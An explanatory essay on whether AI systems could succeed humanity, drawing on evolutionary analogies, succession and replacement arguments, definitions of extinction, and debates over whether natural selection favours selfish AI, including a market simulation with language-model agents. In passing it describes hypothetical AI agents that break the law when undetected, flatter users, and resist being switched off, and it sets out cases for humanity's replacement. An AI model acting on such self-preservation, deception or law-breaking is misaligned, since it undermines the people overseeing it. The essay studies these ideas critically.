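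Some estimates put the overlap of the two populations in Europe at only 5,000 or 6,000 years. Even 7,000 years would be enough for the model if waves came every 50 years and newcomers made up about 3.7% of the tribe each time. The assumption that tribe size stays constant is a bigger problem than timing for anyone who finds dilution a comforting way to disappear. It means that every newcomer replaces a resident, and the model does not track what happens to the residents who are replaced.

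Ancient DNA creates a bigger difficulty. If modern humans kept joining Neanderthal tribes, late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Recent interbreeding should have left several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, but the longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. None of the 16 Neanderthals from less than 50,000 years ago with genome-wide data has recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor 4–10 generations back.

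Amadei and colleagues anticipated some of this, suggesting that the last recognisable Neanderthals came from isolated groups that the newcomers had hardly reached. That is possible, but it makes the model hard to test, and someone should still have found the mixed tribes it predicts. The palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, quoted in Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, thinks the movement went the other way, with Neanderthal groups losing fertile members to human groups. This would explain why the mixed children are found in human groups. It would also mean that a few Neanderthals were absorbed while the communities they left became too small to last.

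Other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without interbreeding. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, show that repeated migration from Africa could have replaced the Neanderthals even if modern humans had no advantage over them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that the Neanderthals' small numbers might have been enough to cause their extinction, through inbreeding, trouble finding mates and chance. The inbreeding explanation now looks weaker, at least in northwestern Europe, where Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent mating between close relatives and no build-up of harmful mutations.

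Neanderthals are a poor example of a cleverer species defeating a less clever one, because nobody has shown that cleverness decided the outcome. If modern humans prevailed because there were more of them, AI systems might similarly displace people from much of what they do without being more intelligent than people, since companies can run very many copies of a model.

### Comparing the three cases with AI

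| | Did the two sides share an ancestor? | Could they have children together? | Did they compete for the same resources? | Did the weaker side make the stronger on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral apes and humans | The apes were the ancestor | They were one line of parents and children | Only with relatives alive at the same time | No |
| Gorillas and humans | Yes | No | Partly, mainly for land | No |
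| Neanderthals and modern humans | Yes | Yes, but rarely | Yes | No |
| Humans and AI systems | No | No | Partly, for electricity and land | Yes |

Shared ancestry may matter to survival because it affects how the stronger side feels about the weaker one. When the IUCN listed the eastern gorilla as Critically Endangered, its director general, Inger Andersen, called the animal "one of our closest cousins". AI systems don't share our ancestry, but they might still resemble us. Russell told CNN that a model trained to imitate human writing could naturally end up with goals similar to those of the people who wrote it. But similar goals can make two parties rivals as easily as friends. Neanderthals wanted much the same things as modern humans, and it isn't clear that this helped them.

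The Neanderthal forecast of partial absorption depends entirely on interbreeding. If Neanderthals and modern humans hadn't had children together, Neanderthals would have died out without passing any DNA to us. People and AI systems can't have children together, so this forecast, like the ape argument, would need some other link.

Gorillas are a better analogy than Neanderthals for competition between humans and AI. Kolodny and Feldman describe modern humans and Neanderthals as occupying the same ecological niche, meaning they lived in the same places in much the same way. AI systems don't eat or raise young, but they need electricity and land for data centers, and people need both for other things. Gorillas likewise lose forest to humans who want the land for other uses. For now, though, people control how much electricity and land AI systems get, whereas gorillas never controlled what humans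 got.

People make AI deliberately, and this is the only feature in the table that AI has and all three biological cases lack. The ancestral apes and the Neanderthals contributed to us only by having offspring, and gorillas did not contribute at all. Breeders also shape other species on purpose, but they are stronger than the species they shape.

Campanella treats this difference as a detail that makes the gorilla problem more alarming, but it also gives people options that no ape had. People can test a system before they release it, build it differently or decide not to build it. Russell's remedy relies on this. He proposes building AI systems that aim to help people get the future they want but start out uncertain what that is, which gives the systems a reason to defer to people when in doubt.

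People can make something on purpose without understanding it. Russell told CNN that even the companies that build large language models don't know how the models work. The apes and the Neanderthals never set out to make anything more capable than themselves, so we can't learn from them whether makers who don't understand their creation would keep control of it.

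## Are AI systems humanity's descendants, and would their survival be ours?

Some writers think AI systems will be humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which predicts that humanity will be usurped by its "own artificial progeny". Moravec expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA would no longer be needed.

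Humans have two kinds of heredity, as Moravec (1991) explains in *The Universal Robot*. Parents pass on DNA, while culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Moravec adds that culture changes much faster than DNA and, measured as information, is already by far the larger part of us. A fully intelligent robot would let culture exist without a biological body, so Moravec calls such machines "the children of our minds". Our genes would survive in libraries but matter much less.

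The claim about information is right if we count only the quantity. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of DNA, and two bits are enough to record each one, so the whole sequence fits into less than one gigabyte. A library of a million books, at roughly one megabyte each, takes up a thousand gigabytes. But the amount of information we inherit is a poor guide to its importance, since a couple of hours of high-definition video can also take up more space than a genome without being a larger part of who we are.

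*The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, predicts that we will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". Altman writes that we could either merge with the machines or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman thinks merging is probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

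Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even the outcome Altman considers good, a merger of humans and AI, would mean the extinction of our species. That is true only of the more radical kinds of merging. Altman's examples range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and such a friendship would neither change our species nor make the chatbot our descendant.

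### What AI systems inherit from people

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote, and they take more from it than facts. They pick up ways of arguing, jokes, manners and prejudices. In post-training, developers then decide which of these habits to encourage. The differences from a child's inheritance are large:

| | A human child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
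| Genes | Half from each parent | None |
| Body | Grows one like its parents' | Runs on computer chips |
| Language and knowledge | From family, school and experience, over many years | Mostly from human text, in weeks or months of training |
| Values | From inborn tendencies and upbringing | From text and from what developers reward |
| Further generations | Has children with another person | People copy its files or train a new model |

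Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York for AI successionists, who believe AI is our rightful heir. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter there that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But libraries preserve human text too, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only the libraries were left. The researcher's view therefore depends on what AI systems do with the text, and perhaps on whether they experience anything while doing it.

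This inheritance may also shrink. Sutton told Patel that systems that depend on human knowledge have repeatedly lost out to systems that learn from their own experience. He expects the same to happen to language models. His example is AlphaZero, which became better than its predecessor AlphaGo at the board game Go by learning only from its own play. If Sutton is right, the most capable future AI systems will take less from our culture than current ones do, and they will resemble us less, even though they will still owe their existence to people.

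### Hanson's literal descendants

The economist Robin Hanson doesn't think it matters that AI systems lack our genes. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which Hanson wrote, describes future human-level AIs as "literally our descendants" and calls it a huge evolutionary mistake to fight them for being strange. Hanson defends this use of the word in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. The argument goes roughly like this:

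1. Natural selection can act on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency.
2. The later things are descendants of the earlier ones, whatever carries the likeness from one to the next.
3. DNA is only one such carrier, and for hundreds of thousands of years culture has driven most of human evolution.
4. AI systems are inheriting nearly all the culture that they are capable of inheriting.
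5. So AI systems are our descendants.
6. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals who live alongside them.
7. So we should indulge AI systems and not treat them as rivals.

Hanson accepts that this definition is very broad. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble's motion is your descendant, though not a valuable one because it shares so little with you and soon stops. A novel is a descendant of its author, and so are the novels it influences. Hanson calls DNA "a temporary choice" that was never going to last.

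Even pebbles can qualify as descendants, so being a descendant can't be enough to deserve our support. Hanson therefore ranks descendants higher if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants, and are more likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. Human children do better than AI systems on the first two criteria, because they inherit our genes and culture and are helpless for years. AI systems may do better on the last.

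The harm to other descendants matters most, because they include every human child. Hanson contrasts descendants with rivals, but AI systems could be both, since they run alongside living people and may compete with them. Even if we favoured AI systems as our descendants, we would still have to stop them from harming people, just as a father who favours one child has to stop that child from hurting the others.

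The claim about an evolutionary mistake is weaker still. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post, accuses Hanson of a basic failure to make distinctions, and genes and culture do need to be treated separately here. Genetic selection favoured parents who protected the children carrying their genes, so someone who resists AI because it might endanger their children is doing what that selection favours. In any case, we have no duty to do what natural selection favours. People who use contraception pass on fewer copies of their genes, and few of them regard this as a mistake.

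One commenter on Hanson's post wrote that people rarely care about descendants merely because they are descendants, and that they care instead about particular people and about traits humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience. Another thought few evolutionary biologists would use "descendant" as broadly as Hanson does. Even if Hanson were right about the word, that alone wouldn't give people a reason to feel about AI as they do about children.

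Culture could still provide the link between humans and AI that the ape argument lacks. But we inherited many of our wants from ancestral apes, whereas a model that learns from text gets descriptions of human wants. Whether it also comes to want what we want depends on how its developers train it.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's argument is about power, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are our descendants. It has four steps:

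1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whose abilities AI has augmented, is inevitable.

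Step 1 is true at the moment. But countries can restrict a technology without a common government, as nearly all of them did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to restrict because it is far more valuable to whoever has it, so the lack of a world authority makes a lasting halt unlikely but not impossible.

Sutton's forecast doesn't really depend on step 2. As Russell pointed out, companies already build large language models without knowing how they work, and AI could overtake people while researchers still lacked a theory of intelligence. This makes succession somewhat more likely than Sutton's argument implies, and less comforting, since we would lose power to something we didn't understand.

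Step 3 is the best supported. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, and AlphaZero played better still. Go is much simpler than the world, but nobody has found a reason why human ability should be the limit in other areas.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Humans did gain power over gorillas, which supports Sutton, but nobody has shown that intelligence is why modern humans outlasted Neanderthals. Within human societies, the most intelligent people are often not the most powerful, because power also depends on numbers, property, weapons and law, and on whether someone wants it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagines robots far more intelligent than people that have no vote and enjoy serving us. They run companies under laws that people build into their software, and human voters tax the companies and live on the proceeds. But he doesn't expect this arrangement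 to extend into space, where machines and altered humans would redesign themselves without human control.

The four steps support "likely" better than "inevitable". If someone accepts step 1 and gives each later step a 90% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance of succession could be higher, because it could also happen in some other way. But since the argument gives no date, and its conclusion covers both machines without any human ancestry and people with better memories, someone could accept all of it and still expect their grandchildren to live in a world that humans run.

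### From replicated to designed beings

Sutton regards succession as part of a larger change, from beings that are replicated to beings that are designed. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, meaning we can make more of them without understanding how they work. People can have children, for instance, without understanding intelligence. Sutton says we do understand how designed beings work, so we can change them in different ways and at different speeds. AI systems would eventually design other AI systems. Sutton counts this as one of four great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life.

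Current AI models have features of both replicators and designed things. People design the training method but not the individual weights it produces. Companies can copy a model perfectly without understanding how it works, which is close to Sutton's description of a replicator. Sutton might reply that the age of design has only just begun. But a system that learned everything from its own experience could also be hard to understand, even for the people who designed its learning method.

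If AI systems designed their successors from scratch, Hanson's claim would be harder to defend. Descent in Hanson's sense requires a likeness that carries over from one generation to the next, but a designer can discard anything, so there might be nothing human left after many redesigns.

Moravec gives two reasons to expect some continuity. Even very intelligent beings couldn't foresee all the effects of changing their basic principles, so they would rarely alter those that had worked. Altered humans would also have reason to stay decent, because a good reputation is valuable to anyone who lives for a very long time. The reputation argument is plausible for beings that have to deal with each other as equals, but it doesn't explain why they would need a good reputation among humans, who would have little to offer them.

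### The forecast and the advice to welcome it

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton presented the same four steps and advised the audience to embrace the change "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The advice doesn't follow from the steps, because an outcome such as death can be certain without being good.

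Sutton has two reasons for optimism that don't depend on the forecast. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and success would be a great achievement. Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change. Sutton agrees, though, that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

Patel accepted all four steps but didn't find them comforting. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, however closely related to us they were. Kinship doesn't make a successor's values acceptable, and being open to change isn't a reason to accept every change. A Russian in the early 1900s who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him.

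Sutton says we can choose whether to regard AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them. Calling them offspring won't affect how much land or electricity they take from people. Patel would rather think of AI developers as parents, who can't plan their children's lives but can teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. When Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on, Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

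Sutton added that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people want, it will be voluntary only for those who want it. Sutton rightly notes that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, but that isn't a reason to give up more influence.

### What would count as human extinction?

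Whether succession would be a form of survival depends partly on why extinction would be bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Going Extinct could involve terrible suffering and the early deaths of about eight billion people. Being Extinct would prevent future people from existing, and Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion of them could live if humanity survives another ten million years.

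The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end all future generations. Most people disagree. For *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but not that it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover.

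If AI systems replaced humanity slowly, as people chose to have fewer children, nobody would have to die early. If those systems had good lives, the future would still contain much that is valuable. Anyone who still objects to this needs another reason, such as that human beings matter to us in a way that equally happy or capable beings would not.

The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests definitions of humanity against imaginary cases. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In another, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but can't rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* still exists in both, but Finneron-Burns thinks humanity has ended, because we value more about it than the presence of human bodies.

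One could conclude that only the abilities and achievements matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to. On these definitions, AI systems could carry humanity on without us. Finneron-Burns resists this and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. The definitions give different verdicts on three possible futures:

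| Definition of humanity | People gradually alter themselves, with consent, into a new species | Humans die out while AI flourishes | Unaltered humans live on without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| Intelligent life from Earth (Bostrom) | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Humans and any moral agents they give rise to (Ord) | Not extinct | Not extinct if the AI systems are moral agents | Not extinct |
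| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Depends on whether their bodies are still human | Extinct | Not extinct if they flourish |

Gradual alteration is closest to what happened to the ancestral apes, and biologists would call it pseudoextinction, but it could go much further than anything in biology. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient compare the two. Once the patient is satisfied, the program takes over and the surgeon removes that layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty, then the old body dies and the patient wakes up in a new one.

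The patient agrees to every step, but may be wrong about what will happen. If the surgeon had copied the brain without destroying it, there would be two people, and the one on the operating table would have no reason to feel safer because the other existed. Moravec suggests that one copy of a person might stay on Earth while another leaves. Finneron-Burns would consider humanity to have ended in a world that contained only such uploaded minds.

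Consent is also more complicated for a whole population than for one patient. Children can't agree to alterations made before their birth, and adults may feel forced to accept alterations if they can't earn a living without them. Moravec's solution protects people who refuse by paying every unaltered human a pension and allowing radical alteration only for people who leave Earth and give up their legal standing as humans. By contrast, a biologist at the New York symposium expected only a select group of people to survive a merger with AI.

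Losing power is not extinction under any of the four definitions. Humans on a comfortable nature reserve, like the one Moravec describes in *The Universal Robot*, would have survived under all of them as long as they flourished. Their position would be much like that of mountain gorillas. Someone who cares about human control has to state that as a separate goal, since "preventing human extinction" doesn't include it.

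### The case for replacement

The idea that it might be good for AI to replace us is older than the current industry. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces it to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes an essay in which David Price calls the technologists who accept this outcome "cheerful apocalyptics".

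*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Shiller, makes a more careful case than most. Shiller assumes we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. They could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. Shiller also assumes we could leave out the cruelty, ageing and unreasonable desires that evolution gave us because it favoured survival over well-being.

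Shiller's moral argument starts from a principle many people accept: we shouldn't benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, for example by heating the climate. This holds even though our choices also affect which people will be born. Shiller argues that we should also accept the reverse, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. On this view, if artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans on the same resources, it would be good to let them take our place.

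Shiller doesn't propose killing anyone or forcing people to stop having children. Each generation of humans could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial creatures for company. Shiller also answers several objections:

- Struggle and imperfection may make our lives better. But we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of them, and designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount is best.
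- We could improve humans instead. But our bodies are hard to alter, and they need a lot of food and land.
- The world would be less diverse without us. But artificial creatures could differ from each other more than humans do, and a small number of humans could remain.

Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, makes a similar case by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than ours, Faggella asks, shouldn't we let it? Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to digital minds taking over. The charge is serious because people have often excused cruelty to outsiders by calling them a different kind of being. If AI systems turn out to be conscious, the fact that they aren't human won't justify mistreating them.

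### The case for keeping humans

Shiller assumes that designers know which systems are conscious and can choose what those systems are like. If developers are instead competing to build the most profitable systems, there is no reason to expect those systems to have the best possible lives.

Uncertainty about consciousness is especially important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI successors would be conscious, and that their lives would then contain ten times as much value as ours. The expected value of replacing us would be twice that of keeping humans (0.2 × 10 = 2), but there would also be an 80% chance of a world in which nobody experienced anything. It would be reckless to replace humans on the basis of that expected value, because extinction is permanent and humans can live beside AI systems while researchers study whether those systems are conscious.

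Shiller's principle also applies only when we would lose comparatively little. For people who want grandchildren, or who want others to continue their language and traditions, even a painless end to humanity would be a great loss. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But racial bias harms people who already exist, whereas deciding not to create successors harms nobody. Shiller would answer that withholding a benefit from future generations is hard to distinguish from harming them. Many people do distinguish the two, and think it is wrong to have a child who will suffer but not wrong to have no children.

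The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose view Finneron-Burns draws on, distinguishes between what matters from the universe's point of view and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the novels may not matter to the universe, but it might matter to us. The *Vox* reporter makes the same point about Faggella's torch, arguing that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." This defends our preference for our own survival without claiming that humans are better than anything that could replace them. But the defense is limited, because conscious AI systems could say the same about themselves.

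A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post about the ideology of replacement, raises a harder problem: anyone who says what makes life valuable has to admit that some other being might have more of it. AI systems could be happier or more creative than us, for example. Attachment to particular people avoids this problem, since parents don't want to exchange their child for a happier one.

People can also value artificial offspring without wanting them to replace us. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. Humans could have that benefit and still go on having children.

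If replacement were voluntary, humans probably wouldn't die out. Shiller allows that people may have a right to choose natural children, and some surely would. A group of 10,000 people that grew by 1% a year would number eight billion after about 1,400 years, if it had the resources. Unless everyone agreed to stop having children, humans would die out only if someone prevented them from having children or deprived them of what they need to raise them.

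### Would people agree to be replaced?

Surveys give only indirect evidence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 64.4% of Americans expect AI to make it too difficult to tell what is human and what is not, and 65.9% expect it to let humanity push beyond its current limits. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. These answers suggest that many people are open to AI and to changing what humans can do, but not that they would accept being replaced, which the survey did not cover.

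Experts have been more explicit about the dangers of AI, though they are far from agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, so better evidence could in principle bring them closer.

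One guest said that people who used AI companions became less lonely. Another accepted the measurements but doubted that a relationship with an artificial partner was the good they were supposed to measure. People could disagree about AI successors in the same way, even if they agreed on everything those successors would do.

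## Does natural selection act on AI systems?

People crave sugar because the craving helped their ancestors survive, and nobody chose to give it to them. If natural selection also acts on AI systems, they could acquire traits that none of their developers wanted, and people would have less say over what their possible successors are like. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have been arguing about this since 2023.

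### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI systems in ways that harm us. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from each other.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
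4. Wherever these three conditions hold, natural selection operates.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, except in special circumstances that AI development doesn't provide.
6. Companies and militaries compete so hard that human safety measures won't be enough to override this selection.
7. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and humans may lose control of their future to them.

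The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. The second is easier to meet than it seems, since even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones if its developers reuse old designs, data and training methods. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this more generally with simulations in which populations evolve even though their members never reproduce.

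Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps something spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. The mothers can then mate again sooner, so a gene that made males care for every cub would not last long. An AI system that takes over a person's job and leaves them unemployed is often selfish in the same sense.

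Competition could favour such behaviour. Suppose two companies use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and to spread. A company is also more likely to keep an agent that would be inconvenient to switch off than one it could easily do without.

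Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which are far more capable but much harder to understand. Selection could also work much faster on AI than on animals, because a generation of AI systems might take minutes.

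The strength of this selection would depend on numbers that Hendrycks doesn't estimate. Suppose that 1% of agents break the law when they can get away with it, and that in each round operators make 20% more copies of these agents than of the others. The ratio of lawbreakers to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, so lawbreakers are in the majority after 26 rounds. Lewontin's conditions are also met if operators dislike lawbreaking and make 20% fewer copies of lawbreakers than of the others, but then lawbreakers that start as half of the population fall below 1% after 21 rounds.

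In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained about the lack of a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics both have many. He wanted any model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can reward AI systems for good work, much as employers use contracts to motivate employees they can't always watch. If the systems did no useful work, people would stop investing in them. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model.

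Cowen's first point is a serious objection to Hendrycks's argument, but it holds only if people can tell what they are getting. Hendrycks notes that a system can also spread by merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear.

### Who controls reproduction?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, but selection reliably produces selfish creatures only when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent being decides what to copy. Hendrycks ignores the distinction because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting what the selected creatures will be like.

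Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. These dogs varied in temperament, inherited it and left unequal numbers of offspring, just as lions do, yet they became the opposite of selfish. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got aggressive ones. An army could likewise breed AI systems to be lethal, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe".

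By their definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI developed it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models in the wild.

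Boudry and Friederich support this with a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. It treats each evolving population as a point in an abstract space whose dimensions are properties that come in degrees. Typical wild animals are in one corner, and doubtful cases such as competing empires are further away. AI differs from wild animals on several dimensions:

- **Copying errors.** Natural selection needs copies that are very accurate but not perfect. In complex cells, DNA copying leaves at most about one error per ten billion letters. Computers can copy a model without any errors, so most variation has to come from deliberate changes.
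- **Lines of inheritance.** Most animals inherit their genes from one or two parents. AI developers borrow ideas from many predecessors and rivals at once, which tangles the lines of descent.
- **Size of the steps.** Animals mostly change through small variations, whereas engineers can redesign a system from scratch.
- **Reasons for success.** In typical cases of natural selection, an animal's own traits explain how many offspring it has. A model may spread because its maker has more money or more customers.
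- **Foresight.** Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

Only the last of these, foresight, does much to answer Hendrycks. Large steps and tangled inheritance make AI less like a wild animal, but they wouldn't stop it from becoming selfish if selfish systems spread faster. Boudry and Friederich agree that foresight is the most important dimension and that it matters more in choosing among variants than in producing them.

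### Does market competition favour selfishness?

Many companies compete to develop AI, with no single breeder in control, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition favours whatever customers, regulators and courts reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

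They admit that AI is harder to regulate than either of these. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it could go wrong. Even the people who build AI systems don't fully understand them. Breeders were in a similar position before modern genetics, and they sometimes produced unexpected and harmful results, such as poisonous potatoes. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, since an assistant that slightly misleads its users might keep its customers for years.

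*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how a market can change a population of agents. All 20 agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

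In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The average agent used about 309 tokens at first, so it lost roughly 209 units per round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which got a modified copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

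| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Tokens per answer at the start | Tokens per answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, agents that wrote out fewer steps saved money but made more mistakes, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The agents can't have been scheming, because they didn't know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory. Rewriting the prompts can't explain the fall in accuracy either, since accuracy tended to rise when the experimenters replaced agents at random. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

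So Hendrycks is right that a market can select for a harmful trait that nobody wanted. But the same agents became accurate when the experimenters changed what they paid for, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the selector. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. They would have more trouble noticing that an investment adviser had left out inconvenient facts, and in such markets competition could make AI systems worse without anyone correcting the problem.

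### What does training select for?

Eric Drexler, a technologist who writes about the long-term effects of AI, doubts that AI systems compete for survival. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, he argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters (a network's weights), architectures (networks' basic designs) and training procedures. Developers keep weights that make fewer errors on the training tasks and designs that produce networks that learn well, regardless of whether the system would have kept itself running.

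Animals have to survive long enough to reproduce, so all their traits evolved in bodies that had to keep themselves alive. AI systems don't have to keep themselves alive, since people can store them, copy them and run them when needed. It is often unclear what would count as an individual AI system, because one product may combine dozens of models that each run briefly for a particular task. An animal that dies before reproducing also contributes nothing to later generations, whereas an unsuccessful step in training still provides information that improves the next step.

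This is also a reply to an argument that Boudry and Friederich leave aside. Some researchers expect AI systems to resist being switched off, whatever their goals, because a system that is off can't achieve them. Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, but denies that ordinary training produces such systems by default.

Drexler does not conclude from this that AI is safe. Language models learn from text written by people who wanted to survive and gain power, so they can imitate behaviour that serves those goals. Selection for pleasing people is itself dangerous, as it has been in social media.

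Drexler's account is convincing for training but less so for what happens afterwards. Once a model is on the market, its maker decides whether to keep or retire the whole model, and customers decide whether to keep using it. A model might last longer because people have become attached to it or because a business can't easily replace it. But a company makes far fewer of these decisions than a training algorithm makes adjustments to the weights, so this selection has had little opportunity to produce an elaborate drive to survive.

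### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. The abstract on The Living Library defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and whatever spreads best takes over. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

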